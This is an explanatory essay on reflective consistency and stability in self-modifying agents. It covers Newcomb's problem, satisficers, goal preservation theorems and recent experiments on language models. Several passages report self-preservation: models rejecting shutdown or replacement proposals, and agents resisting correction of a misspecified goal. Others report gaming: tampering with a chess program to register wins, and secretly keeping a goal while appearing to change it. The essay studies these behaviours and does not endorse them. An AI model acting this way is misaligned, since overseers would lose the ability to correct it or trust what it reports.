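# Reflective consistency, reflective stability and reflectively consistent degrees of freedom

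## What the two terms mean

Reflective consistency and reflective stability are concepts from the theory of agents that can change their own design. An agent here is any system that chooses its actions by some decision rule. Decision theory has mostly dealt with agents whose rule stays fixed while they choose among ordinary actions, such as buying a ticket or opening a box. An artificial agent with access to its own source code can also rewrite the rule it will use for later choices. Reflective consistency concerns whether such an agent can accept keeping its current rule, while reflective stability concerns whether it would accept any other rule.

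The literature treats such a rewrite as building a successor, which may be the agent's own later self or a separate machine. The present agent compares designs, predicts what each would do, and judges the results by its current rule, since the successor's rule is not yet running. Approving a successor means judging it acceptable by that current rule. The agent usually has to do this without knowing the successor's exact moves, much as the programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov, could not foresee its moves. In *Vingean reflection*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this example to show that the programmers could still conclude that Deep Blue would play to win, because they knew how it searched through possible continuations of a game.

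Both terms are Yudkowsky's. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010), a paper for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defined reflective inconsistency for decision algorithms. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) modelled agents that approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, with similar goals, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. The paired definitions in use today come from pages that Yudkowsky wrote for the explanatory site Arbital, including *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, which dates from March 2016. The pages are now on the wikis of two discussion sites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

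### The definitions

A utility function assigns each outcome a number representing how much an agent wants it. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A maximizer takes the action with the highest expected utility.

In the 2010 paper, a decision algorithm is reflectively inconsistent whenever an agent that uses it wishes it had a different one, even if the agent cannot act on the wish. A person who regrets in advance how she will decide is therefore inconsistent too. The notion extends an older one, dynamic inconsistency, in which an agent's preferences reverse as time passes. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, yet prefer a 33/100 chance of $2,500 to a 34/100 chance of $2,400, although the second pair of gambles is the first pair with a 34/100 chance of getting to play. Yudkowsky points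 out that if a preliminary draw decides whether she gets to play, such a person will pay a penny before the draw to set up the riskier gamble, and a second penny after it to switch back to the certain $2,400. Before the draw, she wants her later self to choose differently, so she is also reflectively inconsistent. An agent can be reflectively inconsistent without being dynamically inconsistent, however, because it can wish for another algorithm without its preferences reversing.

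The Arbital definitions concern a property of an agent, and they ask about approval where the earlier one asks about wishes. An agent with some property is reflectively consistent in that regard if it can approve a successor that also has the property. It is reflectively stable in that regard, according to Arbital's *Reflective stability*, if it will construct only successors that think similarly in that regard. A little set notation makes the difference exact. Let O be the set of designs open to the agent, with staying as it is counted among them. Let A be the designs in O that the agent approves, and P the designs in O that have the property. Then:

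- the property is reflectively consistent when A ∩ P ≠ ∅ (A and P overlap);
- the property is reflectively stable when A ⊆ P (A lies wholly inside P).

Stability is the stronger condition, provided that A has at least one member. An agent that approves nothing meets the condition for stability, because no approved design lies outside P, but fails the one for consistency. This can happen in practice if an agent must prove something about a successor before approving it and finds no proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes how a difficulty about proofs held up early work on tiling. A sensible reading of "stable" therefore adds that the agent approves something.

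For maximizers, the 2010 and Arbital definitions of consistency are equivalent. A maximizer approves exactly those designs in O that have the highest expected utility. If P contains only the algorithm the agent now runs, A and P overlap if and only if no other algorithm in O scores higher, which is also when a maximizer does not want a different one. The definitions can differ for an agent that is content with less than the best, because it may rank another algorithm above its own and still find its own good enough.

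Both notions are relative to a property and to a set of options. An agent may be stable in what it wants but unstable in how it chooses, so it is incomplete to say only that an agent "is reflectively stable". If every available design has the property, any agent that approves one is stable with respect to it, whatever the agent would have approved from a wider set. *Vingean reflection* uses a looser wording, in which an agent is stable when it thinks the way it wants thinking to occur. This wording mentions neither the property nor the options, and it fits badly when an agent would accept several ways of thinking without wanting one in particular.

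Neither term implies that an agent is good. According to a note on the page for Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability*, this confusion may lead readers to want agents to be unstable, because they dislike the thought of a bad agent staying bad. They may well be right to dislike it, but the definition covers only what the agent itself would approve of, not what others should.

### Causal decision theory before Newcomb's problem

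The best-known case of reflective inconsistency comes from causal decision theory (CDT), the rule of choosing the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. It arises in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A being called the Predictor, which predicts people's choices very reliably, sets out two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds $1,000,000 if the Predictor expected the player to take only box B, or nothing if it expected the player to take both. The contents are fixed before the player chooses.

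A CDT agent standing in front of the boxes takes both, because its choice has no effect on what is in box B, and both boxes together hold $1,000 more than box B alone. Now suppose that the same agent can rewrite itself, and that it thinks about the problem before the Predictor has made its prediction. If it leaves its algorithm alone, the Predictor will foresee that it takes both boxes, and it will get $1,000. If it adds the clause "if faced with Newcomb's problem, take only box B", the Predictor will foresee that it takes only box B, and it will get $1,000,000. The rewrite causes box B to be full, so CDT itself recommends the rewrite, and the current algorithm is therefore not in A.

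Yudkowsky claims only that the agent prefers some alternative to its present algorithm, which is enough for inconsistency. The agent might prefer a third algorithm to both of these, so the argument leaves open what CDT agents would eventually turn themselves into. The result also requires an agent that cares about the money. A CDT agent could be so proud of its clear thinking that no sum would compensate it for thinking otherwise. It would refuse the rewrite and be consistent, but only trivially, because its utility function places an enormous value on the algorithm itself, apart from its effects, and any decision rule could pass the test that way.

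The decision theorist James Joyce, in a 1999 book that Yudkowsky quotes at length, denies that the inconsistency counts against CDT. His imagined causal theorist, Rachel, admits that it would have been better for her to be the type of person who refuses the $1,000, but says that she envies such people's options and does not endorse their choice. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had argued in 1978 that if someone predicts irrationality and rewards it richly, it follows only that irrational people will do well.

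The worry behind this reply is real, as a second problem, the Alphabetical Box, shows. A superintelligence offers a parent two boxes, A with $1,000 and B with $2,000, and will kill the parent's daughter unless the parent chooses by taking whichever box comes first in the alphabet. Picking box A in order to save the child does not help, because the superintelligence monitors the parent's reasoning and accepts only the alphabetical rule. An expected utility maximizer that can edit its own code should obviously install that rule for the occasion. This makes it reflectively inconsistent, but nobody would conclude that alphabetical order is a better guide to action than expected utility. If inconsistency on any problem at all counted against an algorithm, it would count against every algorithm.

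So Yudkowsky restricts the charge to fair problems, which he defines as those that are decision-determined. In a decision-determined problem, the payoffs depend on what the agent decides and on nothing else about it, including the algorithm it used to decide. The Alphabetical Box fails this test, but Newcomb's problem passes because the Predictor treats everyone who will take only box B alike, however they reach that decision. (Nozick's original version does not quite pass, because his Predictor leaves box B empty for anyone it expects to decide by tossing a coin. That detail has to be removed.) On this view, the charge against CDT stands in Newcomb's problem, because the million was available to any agent that would take only box B.

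A defender of CDT can propose a narrower test that counts only action-determined problems, where the payoffs depend only on acts the agent has already performed. This test excludes Newcomb's problem as unfair, because its payoffs depend on what the agent is going to do. No algorithm outperforms CDT on action-determined problems, so CDT is reflectively consistent within that class, but it is still not reflectively stable. An algorithm that would take only box B in Newcomb's problem can earn exactly as much as CDT on every action-determined problem, so a maximizer that expects to meet no other kind has no reason to prefer either. Both designs are in A, but only one is in P.

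The disagreement is over which of the two tests to use, and the calculation about the rewrite cannot settle it. Yudkowsky rightly points out that his wider class uses no extra information about the agent, since in both classes the agent's own choices fix the outcome. But that won't persuade someone who holds that agents should answer only for what they have done. The dispute hardly matters for predicting what a self-modifying agent will do. A CDT agent that expects Newcomb's problem will rewrite itself if it can, and so will a maximizer that expects the Alphabetical Box. The fairness test decides only whether the rewrite shows a fault in the old algorithm.

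Reflective consistency doesn't guarantee good decisions either. In a footnote, Yudkowsky considers an agent that always takes the first option in alphabetical order. When asked to choose a decision theory, it keeps its own because nothing on the list comes before "alphabetical". This agent will do badly at nearly everything and never see a reason to change. Its consistency also depends on the list, since it would switch to an "aardvark rule" if one were added.

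### Paperclips and pink cars

The standard example of stability is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary agent whose utility function counts only paperclips. P is the set of designs that pursue paperclips. Under ordinary circumstances the agent approves only successors in P, because a successor with other aims would make fewer paperclips. Stability in the goal still allows A to contain many different designs, including some that are faster or better informed than the present agent and some with quite different code. The term "stable" is not praise, since it applies even to an agent that would turn everything within reach into paperclips.

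A satisficer, which accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a set threshold, is the standard example of an agent that is consistent without being stable. People who worry about powerful AI have found the idea attractive because a satisficer might do a job and then stop. *Mild optimization*, another of the wiki pages, uses the example of painting one car pink. Suppose that the utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A maximizer gains nothing from a second pink car, but it may still go to absurd lengths, since a 0.9999 probability that one car is pink beats a 0.999 probability, and it can nearly always do something more to raise the probability. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 accepts any plan that gives at least a 0.95 probability of a pink car.

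The agent applies the same rule when it chooses a successor. It can approve another satisficer that would very probably get the car painted, since that clears 0.95, so A and P overlap. But a maximizer that would reach 0.99999999 also clears 0.95. The threshold has no maximum, so it cannot exclude a successor for trying too hard, and A includes agents outside P. The problem can also arise without a dramatic rewrite, because at many points in its reasoning a satisficer could as easily take the highest-ranking solution as a random good one, and either would satisfy the rule. This defect motivates research on alternatives such as the quantilizer, which picks at random from a top fraction of outcomes.

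### Whether satisficers are even consistent

Five years before the Arbital pages, Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer may have reason to turn itself into a maximizer. The expected value of a utility function U is at least as high given that a maximizer of U exists as it is given that a satisficer of U exists, because a maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes makes another. (Armstrong sets aside the case in which other agents punish maximizers for being maximizers.) A satisficer with a complicated plan to carry out can therefore rewrite itself as a maximizer, leave the plan to that maximizer, and regard its own job as done. If rewriting is easy, this will often be the easiest way for the satisficer to reach its expected-utility threshold.

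The inequality shows that whenever a satisficing successor clears the threshold, a maximizing one does too. That is a good argument that A is not contained in P, which is again instability, but it does not by itself show that satisficers are inconsistent. Inconsistency requires a case in which the maximizer clears the threshold and every satisficer falls short. One commenter on the post raised roughly this objection, asking why the agent would not be satisfied with remaining a satisficer if that is already good enough.

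Another commenter, BruceyB, supplied one, which he himself called contrived. Sally is a satisficer with a target of 9 expected paperclips, and she is about to appear on a game show. The host tosses a coin. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns these down she gets 10. Sally knows that after a win she would accept the 9, because 9 meets her target. Before the toss, then, her prospects as a satisficer are

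½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5,

which is below the target. As a maximizer she would hold out for the 10, and her prospects would be

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9,

which meets it. Sally cannot approve staying as she is, and she can approve becoming a maximizer. Armstrong added the example to his post.

The example needs an assumption about how Sally chooses between options that both satisfy her. After a win, 9 and 10 both reach the target, and the definition of a satisficer does not determine which she takes. Suppose she holds out for the 10 with probability q. Her expected value before the toss is then 8.5 + q/2, which reaches 9 only if q is 1. If she is certain to refuse the first offer, she has no need to rewrite herself, though in this case she acts just as a maximizer would.

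A reply in the same discussion draws on updateless decision theory (UDT), the rule of doing what one would have wanted to commit to before learning one's situation. An updateless satisficer evaluates whole policies before the toss. "Accept the 9" is worth 8.5 and falls short of the target, while "refuse it and take the 10" is worth 9 and meets it. The agent therefore adopts the second policy, keeps to it after a win, and has no reason to rewrite itself. Armstrong took this as support for his own view, since such a satisficer behaves like a maximizer in many situations, and one with limited computing power might still convert itself into a maximizer as a precaution. But the two can still differ. If Sally's target is lowered to 8.5, both policies meet it, so the updateless satisficer may take either one, while a maximizer must still refuse the 9.

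Whether Sally's example shows inconsistency also depends on how broadly P is defined. Suppose she builds a successor that raises its target to 10 after a won toss. That successor refuses the 9, takes the 10 and brings her prospects up to 9, and at each choice it still accepts whatever reaches its current target. The example shows inconsistency if the property is "satisfices with a fixed target of 9", but not if it is "satisfices with some target or other", because this successor is then in both A and P. The example shows instability under either definition, since the maximizer remains in A.

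Much of the discussion under Armstrong's post was about the same question in another form. One critic objected that he should have put the satisfaction in the utility function. If more than 9 paperclips were worth no more than 9, the critic argued, the agent would no longer want to become a maximizer. An agent that valued any number between 8 and 11, and nothing outside that range, would actively resist becoming a paperclip maximizer. Armstrong answered that these agents are already maximizers, with bounded utility functions. The two eventually agreed on the facts and treated their remaining disagreement as one about terminology.

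The terms do mark a difference in behaviour. Consider a gamble with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of yielding 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, for an expected yield of 10. A satisficer with a target of 9 expected paperclips will accept it. An agent whose utility stops rising at 9 paperclips sees almost no value in the gamble and will prefer to make 9 paperclips. This agent has a preference about outcomes that it could pass on to a successor. The satisficer has the ordinary preference for more paperclips over fewer, plus a rule about when to stop looking, and only the rule is at risk when it rewrites itself. Sally wants paperclips just as much after she becomes a maximizer as she did before the coin toss. A designer who chose a satisficer because it would stop at one pink car needed the stopping rule to survive, but only the preference for more did.

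## Whether agents that pursue outcomes keep their preferences

Yudkowsky thinks that preferences about outcomes will normally survive when an agent rewrites itself, as Sally's did. In Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, he illustrates this with Gandhi, who does not want people to be murdered. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill. If he knows what the pill does, he expects that his later self would want to murder people and would do so. The present Gandhi regards those deaths as bad, so he refuses the pill.

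### The premises of the argument

A consequentialist agent chooses actions for the outcomes it expects them to have. Gandhi's reasoning carries over to any such agent, provided that four things hold:

1. The agent ranks all its options by their expected outcomes, and these options include changes to its own code.
2. It scores the outcomes with the utility function it has now.
3. It understands how its code affects the world, so it can foresee roughly what a changed version of itself would do.
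4. A successor with other goals would bring about outcomes that score lower by the present function.

The agent will then reject the successor, even if it has no special attachment to its own goals. Gandhi refuses because people would be murdered, and a paperclip maximizer would refuse because there would be fewer paperclips. Yudkowsky names only consequentialism and the third premise, which he calls "big-picture understanding". He treats the second premise as part of what it means to be a consequentialist, and much of the later dispute is about whether that is justified. The fourth premise concerns the agent's circumstances and is sometimes false.

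This conclusion is about what the agent wants, and an agent can want stable preferences but fail to keep them. It may know that changing its goal would lead to fewer paperclips, yet be unable to tell which edits to its code would change the goal. Similarly, someone may know that brain surgery can alter a person's character but not know which cut would do it. According to Arbital, an agent actually stays stable only if it is skilled enough at self-modification or cautious enough to leave its code alone until it finds a safe improvement. In the set notation used earlier, a clumsy agent tries to keep A inside P but approves a design that it has misjudged. A cautious agent approves only its current design, so it meets the definition of stability but never improves.

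### What "by default" leaves open

Suppose a paperclip maximizer will make 100 clips if it keeps its goal and 5 if it turns itself into a staple maker, so it refuses to change. A staple company then offers to deliver 1,000 clips if it does. Changing would now yield 1,005 clips instead of 100, so the agent accepts. Any payment above 95 clips would have been enough. The agent judged both choices by its present utility function, and only the fourth premise failed. After the change, the new staple maker will refuse to change back for the same reason the old agent first refused.

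"By default" therefore means "unless changing the goal serves the current goal well enough". Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which made goal preservation a standard idea, also listed three such cases. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) review them in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. First, an agent may have preferences about the form of its utility function. Second, the function may take a lot of memory to store. An agent that wants X if some mathematical conjecture is true and Y if it is false could save memory, after settling the conjecture, by deleting the half it no longer needs. Third, an agent might add a term that makes it want revenge even when revenge would do it great harm, because an opponent who can see the term may decide not to attack.

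Miller and colleagues develop the strategic case, in which an agent promises Alice a reward if she treats it well. Suppose, for illustration, that good treatment gains the agent 50 clips and the reward would use up 10 of them. Once Alice has treated it well, the agent does better by keeping all 50 than by giving her the reward and ending up with 40. Alice foresees this and treats it badly, so it gets nothing. If the agent could visibly rewrite itself so that breaking a promise lowered its utility by more than 10 clips' worth, Alice would trust it and it would end up with 40. A reputation for honesty might also lead Alice to trust the agent, but it would work less well for an agent of this kind, because Alice knows that an agent that can repair its credibility with another rewrite has less to lose from cheating.

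Such a change usually requires three conditions. The agent must expect the change to do better by its old utility function, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to observe its function at least in part. The last condition matters because, if the staple company couldn't check, the agent would take the 1,000 clips, secretly keep its goal and finish with 1,100. The paper also predicts that agents under intense competition would give up almost all of their original goals and converge on whatever utility function best influences their rivals. This prediction assumes that doing slightly worse than one's rivals is usually fatal. An agent far more powerful than everything around it has little to gain from such bargains and would keep its goals.

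### What the theorems prove

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes the argument and finds that whether it holds depends on how an agent computes the value of its options. At each time step, the agent in the model chooses an action and also chooses the policy (the rule for picking actions) or the utility function that it will use at the next step. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The agent can install any policy or utility function it can name. Real machines could do less, but if an agent with this much freedom leaves its goals alone, the result covers weaker agents as well.

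The paper compares three kinds of agent, which differ in how they evaluate the future:

| Agent | Scores later events by | Expects later actions to come from |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have by then | its current policy |
| Ignorant | its current utility function | its current policy |
| Realistic | its current utility function | the policy it will have by then |

Theorem 14 shows that it is optimal for the hedonistic agent to install a function that gives utility 1 to everything, whatever the agent then does in the world. Its total is then 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. This happens because the agent scores the future by a function that it is free to replace, so the result still holds if the agent correctly predicts how its later self will act.

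Theorem 15 shows that the ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification, because it predicts that its current policy will keep choosing its actions however it modifies itself. It has no incentive to change its goals, but it may change them by accident or damage its own circuitry.

Only the realistic agent behaves as Gandhi does. By Theorem 16, if its first policy is optimal by the realistic value function, every later policy will choose actions that are as good, by the original utility function, as those the first policy would have chosen. The proof relies on the agent giving every possible observation a positive probability. Installing a policy that would choose badly after any one of them would therefore lower the agent's expected utility, so an optimal agent will not do it. The policy it does install is also optimal, so the same reasoning applies at every later step.

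The paper's example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and wins. Because of a bug, it can also enter a command that resets its utility function to a constant 1. A hedonistic agent enters the command and loses interest in chess. A realistic agent doesn't enter it, because its later self would have no reason to play well and would earn less of the reward that its current utility function counts. However, the theorem doesn't rule out the realistic agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports a win after every move. Doing so is consistent with preserving its utility function, which counts reward. Miller and colleagues similarly hold that when an agent manipulates its own measure of success, its designers were wrong about what its goal was.

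Theorem 16 also holds only on-policy, meaning for the sequence of actions the agent actually takes. A later policy may be terrible in situations the agent's own choices would never lead to. This does no harm in the model, but it might in a physical machine if a hardware fault produced an action the agent had not chosen.

Two of the theorem's assumptions bear on the earlier discussion. The first is that the agent knows what each modification will do, though an agent can want stability without being able to predict this. Everitt and colleagues call relaxing this assumption an important next step. The second is that neither the utility function nor the agent's predictions about its observations depend on which modifications it has made. This rules out Alice's trust and the staple company's offer, in which the delivery of 1,000 clips is an observation that depends on the modification. The theorem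 therefore proves goal preservation only for a world without the strategic exceptions, so it does not contradict them.

An earlier result by Hibbard was weaker. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), he argued that, under some usual assumptions, agents able to modify their utility functions will not choose to. Everitt and colleagues read his proof as showing that some optimal policy never modifies itself, assuming the agent modifies itself only when it strictly gains by doing so. By Theorem 16, every optimal policy is essentially non-modifying, however the agent breaks ties. "Essentially" allows for harmless rewrites, such as one that makes the agent run faster without changing its actions.

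Hibbard's result is a form of consistency, meaning that at least one policy the agent approves will keep acting optimally by the original function. The other result is a form of stability, meaning that every approved policy will. Consistency holds even for the ignorant agent, which can approve staying as it is but can equally well approve something disastrous. Stability is therefore more useful for safety, since a designer wants to know that the agent cannot approve a disastrous change.

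Even then, preserving a goal can defeat the designers' purpose. If they meant the agent's utility function to change as it learned what they valued, a realistic agent would want to keep that function fixed. It may also remove random exploration that lowers its expected utility, and it will resist designers who try to correct a utility function they specified wrongly.

### Does a rational agent have to keep its goal?

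The argument so far assumes an agent with a utility function to preserve. A capable agent need not have one, which limits the argument's scope but doesn't refute its reasoning. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig has questioned whether an AI's final goals must really be final. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to him, restates the case for finality, arguing that an entity may have a mechanism for altering its utility function and still never use it, if it is fixated on maximizing that function and clever enough to foresee the alteration. Both conditions depend on how the entity was built, and intelligence alone doesn't produce the fixation. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* offers some support for a broader claim, finding that instrumental rationality produces a bias towards preserving desires even when they are picked at random. But an agent with this bias may still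 change its desires, and the finding only applies to agents that have desires.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) raise a second objection in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They accept that the agent has a goal but deny that rationality requires the agent to keep it. They are disputing the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same means, including the preservation of those goals. Proponents of the thesis rely only on means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to the ends one has, and not on any standard for choosing ends. Southan, Ward and Semler argue that an agent that abandons its goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has, because it has not yet failed before the change and no longer has the goal afterwards.

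A critic in the LessWrong discussion *a timing problem for instrumental convergence* adapts one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish, but she doesn't press it. The critic holds that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall blue and is neglecting something necessary for it. Southan and colleagues anticipated this objection and answer that means-rationality allows an agent to set itself up to fail at a goal, provided that it will no longer have the goal when it fails. The critic replies that the timing of the failure is irrelevant, because neglecting a necessary means is what makes someone means-irrational, whether or not she later counts as having failed.

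The critic seems to be right about Marian, at least if wanting the wall blue includes caring now about how it will look in two days. Southan's replies in the discussion narrow the disagreement. He accepts that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely and is usually rational. He claims only that AI systems could drop their goals without being instrumentally irrational, and does not predict that they will.

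Southan's accounting is clearest in the case of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it. On Monday night she considers dropping the goal, knowing that a friend will offer her cake on Tuesday. By her present standard, keeping the goal leads to no failures and dropping it leads to one. Southan counts no failures either way, because if she drops the goal, she won't want the cake on Tuesday. An agent that counted as he does would be indifferent between keeping and dropping its goal, so the goal would be reflectively consistent but not stable. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer, by definition, counts failures by its present standard, so the paper does not refute Yudkowsky's argument about maximizers. At most it shows that the second premise does not follow from an agent's being rational and has to be assumed separately, which matters to anyone who wants to predict the behaviour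 of every possible superintelligence.

Other participants in the discussion of *a timing problem for instrumental convergence* thought that the paper described only myopic agents, which look no further than the next step. If two actions each produce 10 paperclips now, and one of them also changes the goal to making cakes, a myopic agent has no reason to prefer either. An agent that counts paperclips over its whole lifespan has reason to prefer the action that keeps its goal. Southan said the issue was what having a goal involves, not myopia. One participant had objected that a goal without any desire for its fulfilment is hardly a goal in the usual sense. Another said that very few people expect a real AI's goal to be an explicit function, and that in systems built by deep learning the goal would emerge from the whole system.

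### Experiments on language models

Developers don't write a utility function into a language model, so whether these systems protect their preferences has to be tested by experiment. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, made an early attempt to test this, using models that are now long out of date. They feared that a model good at long tasks would learn to reconsider plans that weren't working, and that it might one day reconsider its high-level goals too and discard them.

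Their first experiment tested whether models could step back from a task and reconsider their approach. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 started solving quadratic equations by factoring and had to notice when to switch to the quadratic formula. The experimenters interrupted them at intervals to ask whether to change approach. GPT-4 increasingly recommended a change just before it made one, while GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern. However, the answers varied considerably with the wording of the question, and the team had to choose a wording arbitrarily. In the second experiment, four models chose repeatedly among three gambles with average payoffs of 50, 100 and 150. The models did poorly, with no obvious trend by size.

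The third experiment tested preferences by having the two models choose between pairs of cards from the game Dominion, drawn from 50 random sets of six. When the answers formed a cycle, with one card preferred to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, the experimenters asked the model whether to remove it. GPT-4 had fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo and always chose to remove them under all six wordings of the question, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept them. Lucassen and colleagues saw two possible interpretations of the lower number of cycles. More capable models might be approaching stable preferences while still accepting correction, or they might be moving towards resisting it. The cards are a weak test of either interpretation, because a player wants a card for its help in winning. Removing a cycle therefore corrects an inconsistent estimate of how useful the cards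 are without changing the aim of winning.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models more directly about changes to their values. It estimated how models rank pairs of outcomes, then had them evaluate a future in which they would rank a pair in the opposite order. Larger models were less inclined to accept the reversal. Yudkowsky's argument predicts this trend if larger models are more coherent consequentialists, but the models were only rating a described future, and the paper notes that the result does not show them actively resisting changes.

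Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, found that such attitudes depend heavily on what a model has learned to call "I". They trained five open-weight models to identify with their weights, running process, model family, goal or preferences, using 1,200 short dialogues for each self-description. The dialogues expressed no wishes or value judgements. Each trained model then had to approve or reject a maintainer's proposal to end one of these things without affecting task performance. When the proposal would end the thing a model had been trained to identify with, the rejection rate rose on average by 45 percentage points for weights, 52 for the running process, 27 for the family, 8 for the goal and 24 for preferences. Models rejected most other proposals less often than before training.

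Gandhi's reasoning explains little of this, because a model that protects its exact weights when a replacement would do the same work just as well is not protecting an outcome. The reasoning does fit one result. Models trained to identify with their goal approved 95% of proposals to shut them down in favour of an identical deployment, compared with 47% for the untrained models, as one would expect of an agent that cares only that something keeps pursuing the goal. Hao and Ho also report that models whose self-descriptions can apply to several systems at once tend to build a successor as a continuation of themselves.

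Two experiments of November 2026 let models do the rewriting. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models an empty system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation, and let them revise it until they chose to stop or reached a limit. Some of the 54 runs had no goal, and others asked the model to become happier or better. Honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing among the stated values, even in a run of 101 revisions, although their wording changed. The models differed far more in when they stopped. Both Claude models always declared themselves finished, while GPT-4o did so in 11% of runs. But the study measured what the prompts stated, not how the models behaved, and the rewriting didn't change the trained weights. The same underlying model judged every draft, so it could restore the values it tended to produce each time.

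In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), coding agents received different value statements and worked on a benchmark of algorithm problems. When they could edit their values at every iteration, the spread between their scores shrank roughly threefold. Agents that started with "openness", the best performer, did worse than those that could not edit, and agents that started with "conservation", the worst, did better. Perhaps the underlying model never held the assigned values firmly and drifted back towards its own. If the agents were editing to score higher, the ones that began with openness misjudged their edits.

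## Flaws that self-improvement does not correct

An agent that reliably keeps its preferences will also keep bad ones. Yudkowsky extends this observation to other features of an agent with the idea of a reflectively consistent degree of freedom. Alternative properties of a self-modifying AI form such a degree of freedom if an AI with any one of them will, other things being equal, only choose to turn itself into designs that also have that property. His main example is Gandhi's preferences and a paperclip maximizer's, since each agent would keep its own and refuse the other's.

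The word "only" makes this a definition of stability, although it is named for consistency. In the earlier notation, it requires A ⊆ P for X2, whereas consistency would require only that A and P overlap. A stable flaw justifies a stronger warning than a merely consistent one. If a flaw is merely consistent, as satisficing is, the agent may keep or drop it, and a designer can't count on either outcome. If the flaw is stable, the agent will reject every design that lacks it, unless something like the staple company's offer gives it a separate reason to accept one.

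Yudkowsky contrasts these properties with ordinary shortcomings, such as having trouble understanding general relativity, losing to humans at poker, or crashing at the sight of a dolphin picture. If an AI is improving itself and its general understanding of the world, its programmers can expect such problems to disappear without any special effort, because they make the AI worse at getting almost anything it might want. A paperclip maximizer that crashes when it sees dolphins makes fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to fix the crash under its present utility function. But wanting paperclips instead of human flourishing doesn't reduce the number of paperclips it makes, so by its own standards it has nothing to fix.

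### Values, and concepts that depend on them

Yudkowsky calls the freedom in utility functions "Humean", after the philosopher David Hume, who argued that facts alone do not settle what ought to be. This freedom also affects concepts that look factual. Yudkowsky (2016) points out in *Humean degree of freedom* that an AI asked to report any important impacts of an action must make a calculation that depends on preferences, because an impact is important only if it changes something that somebody cares about.

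The wiki page *value laden* describes an AI that must cure cancer without important side effects. One drug raises thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5%, which probably matters little. Another raises serotonin by 5% and noticeably changes the patient's mood, which most people would think matters a lot. An AI can know everything about both chemicals and still not distinguish the important side effect from the unimportant one. The same difficulty arises with cases missing from the training examples. If programmers teach an AI the category "person" without including a cryonically frozen brain, the simplest category that fits their examples will probably group the brain with rocks.

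One response is to replace the value-laden concept with a broader one. "Any impact at all" covers everything people care about and far more, yet it may be much easier to specify than "bad impact", just as a library of every possible book takes less information to describe than a library holding one particular book. The AI could then minimize all side effects and check the remaining ones with a human operator.

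Yudkowsky also describes reflective degrees of freedom as information that an AI does not learn automatically by becoming smarter, which is a little too strong for human values. What people consider an important side effect is a fact about people, and a system that had read enough of their writing could predict it well. But the reading would not give the system a reason to act on the prediction. A paperclip maximizer, for example, might use an excellent model of human values only to bargain with humans.

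### What causal decision theory turns into

A CDT agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem will rewrite itself, and what it becomes depends on when the Predictor examines it. Suppose the agent gains access to its own code at noon and must decide how it will play two games that evening.

In one game, the Predictor will examine the agent at one o'clock. The agent rewrites itself before then, and the rewrite can causally affect the prediction, so the agent installs a rule of taking only box B in this game.

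In the other game, the Predictor examined the agent at eleven o'clock. Let p be the probability that box B is full. CDT holds p fixed, because nothing done at noon can affect an examination at eleven. Taking only box B is then worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is, so the agent rewrites itself to take both. A good Predictor will have foreseen this rewrite from the agent's code at eleven and left box B empty.

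The literature calls the resulting design "son of CDT". According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, it acts as if it controls only things that are both logically correlated with its actions and causally downstream of its own creation. A UDT agent has no such cut-off and would take only box B in both games. This difference persists because every later agent that son of CDT builds will keep noon as its dividing line. In 2010, Yudkowsky claimed only that a CDT agent would imitate his own one-boxing theory on "a large class of problems", and the eleven o'clock game falls outside that class.

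*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) explains why the process stops there. The paper defines an agent's "optimization target" as its preferences together with its method of working out what each action would lead to. CDT's target drifts because at every moment it treats a little more of the past as fixed. For example, suppose an agent will play a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own copy, where mutual cooperation gives each side 2 and mutual defection gives each side 1. Before the copying, CDT recommends a rewrite that makes both copies cooperate, but afterward it recommends against the same rewrite because neither copy can now affect the other. An agent that foresees this drift will want to prevent it, so it builds a successor that always does what would have been best as calculated at the time of the rewrite. Because the successor's target no longer drifts, it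 sees nothing to fix.

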